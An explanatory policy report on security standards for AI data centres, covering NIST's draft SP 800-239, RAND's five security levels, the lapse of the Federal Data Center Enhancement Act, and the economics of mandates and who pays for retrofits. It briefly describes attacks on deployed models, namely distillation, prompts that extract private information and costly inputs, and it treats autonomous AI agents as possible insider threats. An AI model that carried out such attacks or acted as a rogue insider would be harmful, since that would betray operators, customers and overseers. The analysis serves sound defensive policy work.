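# Voluntary and mandatory federal security standards for AI data centres, and who pays for retrofits

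## AI data centres and the federal rules that cover them now

An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. American companies are building them very fast. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a think tank, puts investment in new sites at more than $500 billion. Federal agencies have begun to write guidance on protecting these sites from spies, saboteurs and breakdowns, but private owners can mostly ignore it without breaking the law.

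### What the sites hold and who runs them

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal body that writes technical standards), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds racks of accelerators, the chips that perform AI's intensive calculations. Fast links connect the accelerators within and between racks, so the whole hall can work on one model as a single supercomputer. The storage zone holds the models and their training data, much of it raw video, audio and documents. Users and outside software connect through the access zone, and administrators run everything from the management zone.

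A data centre's computers depend on power distribution, cooling, fire suppression and door controls, which engineers call operational technology. These systems are simpler than the chips, but someone who gets control of the cooling can shut down every computer in the building. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), thinks people overlook operational technology.

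An attacker might want the chips, which the US restricts through export controls to keep them from adversaries. The model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, may be worth more. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. An attacker might also want the training data or the customer workloads, meaning whatever banks, hospitals or government agencies run on the machines they rent.

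Up to four companies can be involved in one site. A landlord owns the land and the building. An operator runs the facility day to day. A cloud company owns the machines and rents out computing time, and an AI developer rents that time to train or run its models. One firm can fill several of these roles, and Google fills all of them at some of its sites.

Where the roles are split, so is the responsibility for security. Data centre owners, many of them large Silicon Valley companies, have so far decided for themselves what physical protection they want, according to Bloomberg Government. Erich Sanchack, head of Salute, which supplies guards and other services to operators, compares his company to a road builder with no control over the traffic. Some tenants take a whole building, while others share one and share the blame when something goes wrong. *Data Center Security* (2026), from the law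 firm WilmerHale, advises developers to settle in their contracts who must protect what. Without such terms, an AI developer could have no say over the physical security of the building that holds its most valuable asset.

### Theft, sabotage and interruption

Theft means taking chips, customer data or, most seriously, model weights from the site. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that someone who stole a model could replicate it cheaply, plant vulnerabilities in it or skew its outputs. It is hard to know how often such thefts succeed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. The American Security Project points out that few physical intrusions reach the authorities or the public, because no general rule makes operators report them. The small number of public reports is therefore weak evidence that the sites are safe.

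Sabotage means damaging or corrupting what is inside. Often the saboteur already has a pass. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project put breaches by insiders at five times the number by outsiders, and no federal rule requires background checks for everyone who works in an AI data centre. Outsiders do try, however. Protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside the buildings. Hackers can do damage from much further away: in 2024 a group linked to the Security Service of Ukraine claimed to have all but destroyed a data centre that Russian military, energy and telecoms operators used. (That is the attackers' own account of the damage.)

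A saboteur could disrupt a data centre by attacking the electricity and water supplies it depends on. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cyber defence agency, reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The hackers wanted to be able to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. One of the groups, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and drinking water.

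Interruption is any stop in service, malicious or not, including those caused by floods, high winds and wildfires. Of the 97 data centre markets that the analytics firm First Street tracks, 79% face an acute risk from such hazards. The worry is mainly about everyone who relies on the data centre. CISA had started to study how a failure might spread from data centres into sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown had halted that work by April 2026, Bloomberg Government reported.

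The best-documented case occurred in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026). The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage. According to the American Security Project, this was the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. Iranian state media said the purpose was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

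To prepare for the loss of a building, AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that stand some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other, so that one can take over from another. In the first days after the strikes this seemed to have worked, and the disruption looked local and limited. But six months later, on 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. It also could not restore anything held only in Bahrain, where the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

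This has limited relevance to domestic policy because these were general cloud sites next to a war, and the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS facilities are there to stop intruders, not drones. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data centre can do very little about a bomb from an F-16. A second copy stored far away would have saved the customers' data. A standard could require such copies, but spare capacity in another region is bought separately from the guards and encryption that stop a thief, and an operator could do well on one and badly on the other.

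### Voluntary, conditional and mandatory

A rule about any of this can bind firms to different degrees, and the terms matter for everything that follows.

- A **voluntary standard** is a published set of security measures that no law or contract obliges a firm to adopt. The NIST draft is an example: private organisations may use it or leave it alone.
- A **conditional requirement** binds only firms that accept a federal contract, site, permit or payment. A cloud company that wants to host federal systems must meet the security baseline known as FedRAMP, and a company that does not want the business can skip it.
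- A **mandatory standard** binds every covered firm by law, with penalties for breach, as the cybersecurity rules for the high-voltage power grid bind the companies that run it.

### The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act

The only recent federal law specifically on data centre security has lapsed, and it never covered most AI data centres. Congress passed the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act in 2023 as part of the annual defence bill. It replaced provisions of an earlier law that had pushed agencies to consolidate their data centres and run them more efficiently. The new Act told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to set requirements for cybersecurity, resilience and availability, which OMB did in memorandum M-25-03. Both the Act's provisions and the memorandum were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Federal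 CIO Council's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*.

According to TechRadar's *A key US data center law covering security and sustainability*, the Act governed facilities that federal agencies owned, operated or maintained. It also covered some that contractors ran for them. A private company training a model in its own building had no duties under the Act.

In June 2026 Wired reported that the government had no clear plan to renew or replace the Act. Gizmodo's *US Government Reportedly Allowing Federal Data Center Rules to Expire* repeats a federal employee's remark to Wired that no data centre policy had ever before expired without years of behind-the-scenes work on a successor. The Act lapsed on 1 October, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. On 18 November, in *Federal Data Centers*, GAO was still asking Congress to reauthorise the law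 or pass a new one that takes account of AI.

GAO also checked how well agencies had complied while the law was in force. Of the 21 large agencies that reported having data centres, four fully met the requirement on information security and physical security as of August 2026. The other 17 met it in part, a rating that covers agencies that missed a single criterion as well as those that missed most of them. Two agencies fully met the requirement to keep systems available for the agency's mission, and many could not show that they had a process for working out how much downtime they could tolerate. No agency fully met all five of OMB's requirements. Although these rules were binding and applied to the government's own buildings, few agencies could document full compliance with the security or availability requirements.

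NIST still sets minimum security requirements for federal systems under an older statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The lapse removed the rules that covered data centres as facilities.

### What reaches private sites

Most of the federal law that applies to private AI data centres concerns who may own, supply or use the site. WilmerHale describes the main rules. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies, can review foreign investment in a project and some property deals near listed military installations or within certain ports. The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts access to certain data by "countries of concern" and people tied to them. Export controls require companies to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and how they plan to use advanced chips. A company that suffers a breach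 may have to disclose it under state notification laws or the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for public companies.

An operator could comply with all of this and still have a poor fence, unvetted night staff and model weights that any administrator can copy. FedRAMP comes closer to a real security standard and includes physical protection, but an operator that hosts no federal systems has no obligation under it. Data centres also lack a critical infrastructure sector of their own, which would give one federal agency responsibility for them. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of April 2026, the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements specific to data centres.

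### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The administration wants security standards, at least for its own most sensitive work. A short passage in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, covers high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, which must withstand attack by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead work on new technical standards for these centres, in collaboration with industry. It also recommends that agencies adopt classified computing environments for AI.

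The plan only recommends these standards. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it does not bind agencies or private companies. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that do bind agencies. They deal with "biased" AI models in federal procurement, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None is about security standards for data centres.

For private owners of critical infrastructure, the plan proposes only guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. Such sharing relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they give cyber threat information to the government. That law has needed repeated extensions, and a stopgap funding bill most recently moved its expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber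 info-sharing law*.

Work on the standards has been slow. In June 2026, nearly a year after the plan, the American Security Project wrote that they had yet to appear. NIST published its draft the following month, covering only the computing equipment and not the building, the staff or the supply chain. The plan asked for standards for military and intelligence sites, but Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge in the draft's statement of authority that NIST guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. Private companies may use the text as they please.

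By the time a full standard exists, many of the data centres it covers will already have been built. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. Should the standard be mandatory for the private firms that run these sites? And should operators, their customers or taxpayers pay to bring existing sites up to the standard?

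## What a security standard for AI data centres would contain

Whether the standard should be voluntary or mandatory and who should pay for retrofits both depend on what operators would have to do to meet it, and nobody has finished writing it. The federal text furthest along is NIST's July 2026 draft, Special Publication (SP) 800-239. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge in their conclusion that AI data centres still lack established security standards and best practices of their own. Private research groups have worked on parts that the draft lacks, including a scale for grading how well a site protects its model weights.

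### What NIST's draft covers

Guo and Tomlinson begin with supercomputers, the machines that scientists use for large simulations. AI data centres inherited much of their design from supercomputers, and NIST already publishes security guidance for them, so the draft mostly covers what changes when a supercomputer runs AI. The draft presents 14 threats and challenges in a single list, but most of them mainly affect one of the four zones.

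The access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it takes requests from outside all day. An attacker can send a model huge numbers of ordinary-looking questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. Other attackers write prompts that get the model to disclose private information, or send inputs that need so much computation that the service slows down for everyone. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and responses and screening prompts before they reach the model.

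In the computing zone, several customers may share the same accelerators. If the operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Defective chips that slip through factory testing can also produce wrong results without any attack and without raising an error. The draft's main remedies for tampering and snooping are in the hardware. A "root of trust" is a component that verifies software before it runs. "Confidential computing" keeps data encrypted and isolated while the chips work on it, so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it, which is useful to AI developers that rent their machines.

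The storage zone holds what a thief most wants, and a saboteur could also corrupt the training data there. Guo and Tomlinson suggest keeping a history of who has used each dataset and model version, so that unusual behaviour is easier to spot. A dishonest administrator could do the most damage in the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders because they act autonomously. They propose "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. They also want a person to approve critical actions, such as releasing a model to customers.

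The draft leaves out the building, the staff and the supply chain, as well as the site perimeter and the controls for power and cooling. Some of these gaps are odd, because Guo and Tomlinson warn about insiders and hardware with backdoors, yet vetting staff and suppliers is left to a separate NIST effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop that July, *Securing AI Data Center*, included the omitted subjects, so the agency is at least discussing them.

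Even within its scope, the draft has few requirements that an inspector could check. For example, AI data centres "must strive to detect and mitigate" distillation attacks, but the draft does not specify how many an operator has to catch.

The public could comment on the draft of SP 800-239 until 25 September 2026. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published the comments, a revised draft or a final version. NIST released a draft of its guidance for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), in May 2025 and published the final text a year later. At that pace, SP 800-239 would be final in the summer of 2027. It would still be an analysis, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as groundwork for security guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

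### Why ordinary standards fit badly

Companies can already choose from many security standards. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", for federal systems. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compares these and other common standards with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and a single tenant and trains frontier models, the most advanced of their time. FAI concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training.

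In an ordinary data centre, security staff inspect the network traffic that enters and leaves. They also divide the network into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. In a training cluster, the heavy traffic is internal. Thousands of accelerators each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, often by reading and writing one another's memory directly. The links between them have no points at which to inspect the traffic, and anything that slowed it would slow the training run. Segmentation also helps less, because the accelerators are supposed to work as one machine.

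Management controllers are another poor fit. Each server has a small separate processor on its motherboard, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or update the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so reinstalling that system may not remove an intruder from the controller. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the software on such controllers and built nine working exploits. Ordinary servers have these controllers too, but in a training cluster a single compromise can spread across the whole cluster. FAI recommends isolating the management network, giving it the highest level of protection and vetting the companies that supply its software.

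A standard would also cover checkpoints, the copies of a model's state that operators save at intervals during training so that they can resume from the last good copy after a failure. Hardware in a very large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failure can halt a training run that lasts weeks. An auditor with a conventional checklist might treat checkpoints as ordinary backups, but each one is a portable copy of the model that could be stolen. Guo and Tomlinson recommend checkpoints to keep training going, while FAI wants operators to guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems. A standard would need both rules, because rewarding only resilience would encourage operators to make more copies without protecting them.

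FAI suggests an overlay, a document that adapts an existing list of controls to a special kind of system. It would start from the SP 800-53 controls for "high-impact" systems, those whose failure could be severe or catastrophic, and specify where AI hardware needs a different control or an adapted version of the usual one. Existing auditors and companies that already follow SP 800-53 could work with the overlay.

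NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, though it says they are voluntary. Their baseline may also be too low for this purpose. NIST's (2026) outline of an overlay for predictive AI assumes that the system is "moderate-impact". Nor can an overlay make an operator inspect traffic at a point where the equipment to do so has not yet been invented.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND tried to determine how strong an attacker a set of controls would stop together, which a list of controls does not show. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and insider-threat specialists. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

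| Level | Whom it is meant to stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, or better ones trying many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine work | Intelligence agencies running one of hundreds of operations a year |
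| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority work | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

Each security level adds measures to those of the level below. At SL1 and SL2 they are mostly what a careful company does anyway, such as prompt software updates, strong login checks and encryption. SL3 adds specific protections for the weights. The developer gathers all copies on a few closely monitored systems, reduces the number of people with access, and lets staff and software use the model only through interfaces that resist copying. To defend against states, RAND proposes changes to the hardware and the building, including physical limits on how much data can leave and, at the highest level, networks completely isolated from outside. RAND is less confident about SL5, where it says a site "could plausibly" defeat its attackers, than about the lower levels, where it says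 sites "likely" do.

The scale has two limits as the basis for a standard. It covers only theft of the model weights, not sabotage or interruption. It also relies on RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do, which are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods.

Attackers have also changed since 2024. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes fully autonomous attacks possible. If so, an amateur in 2026 may manage an attack that required a professional in 2024, and the measures RAND listed for SL1 or SL2 may no longer stop the people they were meant to stop.

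The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works across the industry, has turned the top level of the scale into draft requirements. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a 43-control overlay on SP 800-53 and is meant to make protection against states achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The standard is still at version 0.1 and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead.

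RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make AI systems better and proposes another five levels for protecting them. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could use proven technology to build very secure data centres now if the sites only run finished models and the companies accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that the restrictions would rule out many other uses.

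### Telling operators what to do, or whom to stop

A rule can be prescriptive, specifying what the operator must do, or outcome-based, specifying what the site must withstand and leaving the method open. Most of SP 800-53 is closer to the prescriptive approach, while RAND's levels are defined by outcomes.

Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways. This could be a strong defence for model weights because the files are so big. A one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to leave over a link running at 100 gigabits per second, but more than nine days over one capped at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

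A prescriptive rule might read: "Outgoing traffic from any network that holds model weights must not exceed 10 megabits per second." An inspector could check that in an afternoon, and the operator would know exactly what to buy. But the limit would suit some sites and not others, because 10 megabits per second can carry a lot of text but very little video. Even at a site that complied fully, a thief could compress the weights before sending them or carry out a checkpoint on a drive.

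The outcome-based version might read: "An attacker with the resources of a leading intelligence service, in control of any one server, must be unable to remove a usable copy of the weights." This would cover both the compressed file and the drive, and it would let an operator use something better than a speed limit. But compliance would be hard to prove. An operator can hire professional hackers to test the site, but not a leading intelligence service, and if the hackers fail to break in, a more capable attacker might still succeed. The lack of a known theft wouldn't prove compliance either, since the operator may never notice one.

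A workable standard would probably combine a required outcome with a published list of measures. Operators that implemented the measures would be treated as meeting the outcome until the list was next revised. RAND's security levels roughly do this already, since each pairs a class of attacker with a set of benchmark measures. The list would need frequent revision, or operators would keep passing inspections with measures designed to stop the attackers of a few years ago.

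### What to write first

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes writing the standard in phases. The first would set out current best practice, and later ones would raise security to a level that could keep out sophisticated state attackers. Governments could use even the first version in procurement and export rules, and companies could cite it to insurers, investors and customers.

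This order is practical because some of the defences against states still need research, so data centres could not yet meet a standard that required full protection. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic emissions or power use to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Outside researchers struggle to study the problem because the chip designs are not public.

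The plan's weakness is that the buildings are going up during its opening phase. IAPS itself says that security features are simpler and more cost-effective to include at the outset than to add later. For this reason, the SL5 Task Force instead starts with whatever takes longest to build. A standard could combine the two approaches by applying current best practice to all sites and also requiring new ones to leave room for the shielding and separate networks that a higher security level would need. Neither NIST's draft nor FAI's overlay proposal goes into that kind of detail.

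### Why an unfinished standard is hard to make mandatory

A voluntary standard can be vague, because a company that finds a recommendation unclear can ask NIST or ignore it. Once there are penalties, the company has to know what would put it in breach. American courts can throw out a fine when the rule gave no fair notice of what it required, so wording such as "must strive to detect" would be a poor basis for one.

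A binding rule also has to name who is responsible. The draft describes security in a shared data centre as the joint responsibility of operators, model owners and tenants. But *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, points out that the draft's discussion of specific measures focuses more on operators. That could make an operator responsible for checkpoints that its tenant creates, copies and controls. If Congress made the draft binding unchanged, the law would require operators to guard the computers but leave securing the building's doors to their discretion.

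Finalising the text early is risky too. Companies would buy equipment to meet the first version and then have a reason to resist a second version that made it useless. But waiting for a complete standard means that every site that opens in the meantime may need a retrofit.

Contracts may bind some firms before the standard is complete. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that NIST publications often end up in contracts, as SP 800-53 did through federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, and the Pentagon is working on a security framework for AI contractors. IAPS recommends that AI companies report security incidents to the government, a duty that could begin before the technical details are settled. OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A reporting rule would still need agreed definitions, and FAI found that existing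 standards have no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of model weights or tampering with a checkpoint.

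## Whether firms would spend enough without a mandate

A breach at an AI data centre can hurt people who have no connection to the company that runs it. If thieves steal a model that is good at finding software flaws, they may use it to attack hospitals or banks that never dealt with its developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because the firm whose decisions cause it does not bear it. IAPS counts harm to national security and to competitors among these externalities, and thinks they make private firms likely to underinvest in security.

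A firm considering an upgrade compares the price with the losses it expects to avoid itself. If most of the damage would fall on others, it will turn down some upgrades that would be worth buying if everyone's losses were counted.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an operator can buy a $200 million upgrade that lowers the chance of a serious breach by 5 percentage points over the life of the site. A breach would cost the operator $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion.

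The operator's expected gain is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. The upgrade costs $200 million, so the operator declines it. The expected gain to society as a whole is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million, which is $300 million more than the upgrade costs.

The government could change the decision by requiring the upgrade or by helping to pay for it. A payment of $100 million brings the operator to break-even, and anything above that makes the upgrade profitable. The total gain is the same either way, but different people bear the cost:

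| Gain or loss compared with no upgrade | Mandate | Payment of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | −$100 million | $0 |
| Taxpayers | $0 | −$100 million |
| Everyone else the breach would hurt | +$400 million | +$400 million |
| Total | +$300 million | +$300 million |

Under a mandate, the operator may pass some of its loss on to customers through higher prices.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the upgrade cost less than $100 million, the operator would buy it anyway and a payment would be wasted. If it lowered the chance of a breach by only 1 point, the total benefit would be $100 million and a mandate would make the country poorer. In practice, nobody has a reliable figure for the harm to others. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power, there is little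 precedent for how a private firm's security lapse in AI could seriously harm society. It suggests that the policy choice may therefore depend on how policymakers perceive the risk.

The example also assumes that the operator would bear the whole $2 billion loss. If it rents the site to an AI developer, most of that loss might fall on the developer. The two can solve this by agreeing on a higher rent for a safer building, but the hospitals and banks have no part in that contract.

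### Firms already guard valuable property

Opponents of a mandate can reply that the example understates what firms stand to lose. IAPS says that frontier model weights are the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many of the companies that make them have plenty of money and technical skill. In the example, a firm would buy the upgrade without a mandate if a breach would cost it more than $4 billion. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A theft that reduced that value by half a percent would exceed the $4 billion threshold.

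But a theft might cost the developer far less than that, even when it does the public great harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model for its own hackers, the developer may lose no customers and may never learn of the theft. The developer will also replace the model with a better one before long, while the stolen copy remains as dangerous as it was.

The case for a mandate is weaker for interruptions than for espionage. When a data centre goes offline, its customers notice immediately and the operator loses revenue, so operators have a stronger commercial reason to buy backup generators than to defend against spies.

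### The race between developers

Competition gives firms a second reason to underspend on security. IFP, a think tank, argued in its 2025 series *Compute in America* that American AI firms are racing to build more powerful models, and that a firm that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. IFP calls the resulting underinvestment a "market failure". Mitch and colleagues add that developers may cut corners on security if they believe their peers are doing so. They cite former employees of leading AI companies who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down.

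Security can slow a developer's work as well as cost money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In 2026 it built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, largely to find out how much productivity it would lose. This included work towards networks with no outside connection. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

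Suppose the firm in the worked example is a developer running its own site, and the upgrade delays its next model by a month, during which rivals take $300 million of its business. The upgrade now costs the firm $500 million for the same $100 million benefit, so the government would have to pay it $400 million instead of $100 million. But most of the extra $300 million is not a loss to the country, because the business has gone to other firms. If every developer had to make the same upgrade at the same time, none would lose customers to the others, so a mandate could cost each firm less than upgrading alone.

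One firm's security also does less good if a rival with an equally capable model is not secured, because a thief can steal the rival's model instead. Most of the $400 million benefit to others would then disappear. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), some protections reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. This favours rules for the whole industry over payments to a few willing firms.

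Competition does not always stop firms from slowing down for security, however. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It did so after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. But this was a temporary response to specific warnings, and a defence against foreign spies has to be in place before there is any warning.

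### What the leading developers promise

Eleven companies have published safety policies that cover the security of model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The leading developers' commitments differ in how strong an attacker they aim to stop and in what they allow if rivals do less.

Anthropic originally committed to introducing stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop routine operations by leading state hackers, is only a recommendation. It covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological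 weapons, and models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve protections that it describes as effective against most attackers.

Google DeepMind raised its security bar for models open to dangerous misuse in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the new level, 2+, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company's 2025 framework reserved its highest protections, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving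 AI. But Google DeepMind can still decide that a lower level is adequate, for example if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass it with equally poor security.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 assessments, two of the general standards that FAI found were not written for AI training. According to the framework, OpenAI also encrypts unreleased weights and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. The company wrote the framework partly to comply with a California law and a European Union code. Some of what firms now publish about their security is therefore a response to legal requirements, which makes it harder to tell what they would do without those requirements.

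Outside reviewers have given such policies low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gave none of nine companies an overall grade above C+. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. These reviews cover safety management in general, so they are weak evidence about the physical security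 of a particular building, but better evidence that a firm may withdraw a voluntary promise when its rivals have not made the same one.

### How secure the developers are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most direct recent estimate, placing the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to keep out state hackers. According to the essay, Anthropic has made some progress towards SL4, for example by allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. This is one commentator's judgement, and the companies keep many details of their defences secret.

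The essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations. A badly configured publishing system had revealed the model's existence early, and the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these incidents, as described, involved stolen weights or a break-in at a data centre, but they show that a company with a strong commercial interest in secrecy can still make basic mistakes.

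Anthropic is also investing in security that no federal rule requires. On 19 October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to its goals, because it is building more of its own. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The company calls its roadmap goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and it can change them. Its prototypes of extreme security did not focus on comparable physical protection, because the company prioritised other work.

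RAND's interviews do not show whether firms spend too little on security. From January to March 2025, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They asked which protections companies found hardest and where government help would be most useful, not how much companies spent. Few of those interviewed were current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

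The answers suggest that money is only part of the problem. Interviewees said that the government's threat information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that dealing with so many agencies was confusing. IFP thinks that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the most sophisticated attackers without help from the intelligence agencies. A mandate can make firms willing to pay for defences, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. The government does not always have that knowledge either, since foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, according to IAPS.

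### What a mandate could get wrong

Even if firms spend too little, a bad rule could make things worse, for instance by becoming outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. AI security changes much faster than that. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

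A required outcome paired with a regularly revised list of measures would reduce this danger. Congress could also start with things that change slowly, such as fences, staff vetting and building layout. This would help less with software and chips. Even NIST's supercomputer guidance, which carried no penalties, took a year to finalise.

Compliance can also displace real security. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are safe once they complete the steps. Collecting evidence for auditors can also take up time that engineers would otherwise spend looking for intruders. Voluntary certificates can have the same effect, but if a voluntary measure turns out to be useless, a company can drop it without waiting for the government to change the rules.

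Regulators could rely less on paperwork and more on inspections and simulated attacks. Mitch and colleagues found that self-assessment alone had left serious gaps in other industries, so some independent checking is necessary. But they also warn that the government may lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. Inspectors who know less than the people they inspect will tend to check whatever is easiest.

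A mandate would burden small firms most, because many security costs do not shrink with the size of the site. The hypothetical $200 million upgrade would add 2% to the cost of a $10 billion campus and 40% to that of a $500 million one. The obvious answer is to exempt small firms or give them lighter duties. Mitch and colleagues outline a regime in which a developer's obligations would depend on how much computing it uses to train its models.

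A data centre company's size is a poor guide to the risk. A small operator may rent its machines to a leading developer, and if the law exempts that operator, thieves can reach the developer's model more easily there than at a regulated site. Congress could instead base the duties on what a site holds. That would cover the small operator but leave it with the full bill, and it might give up such tenants to Amazon or Google. The mandate would then make the industry more concentrated, unless someone helped smaller firms pay.

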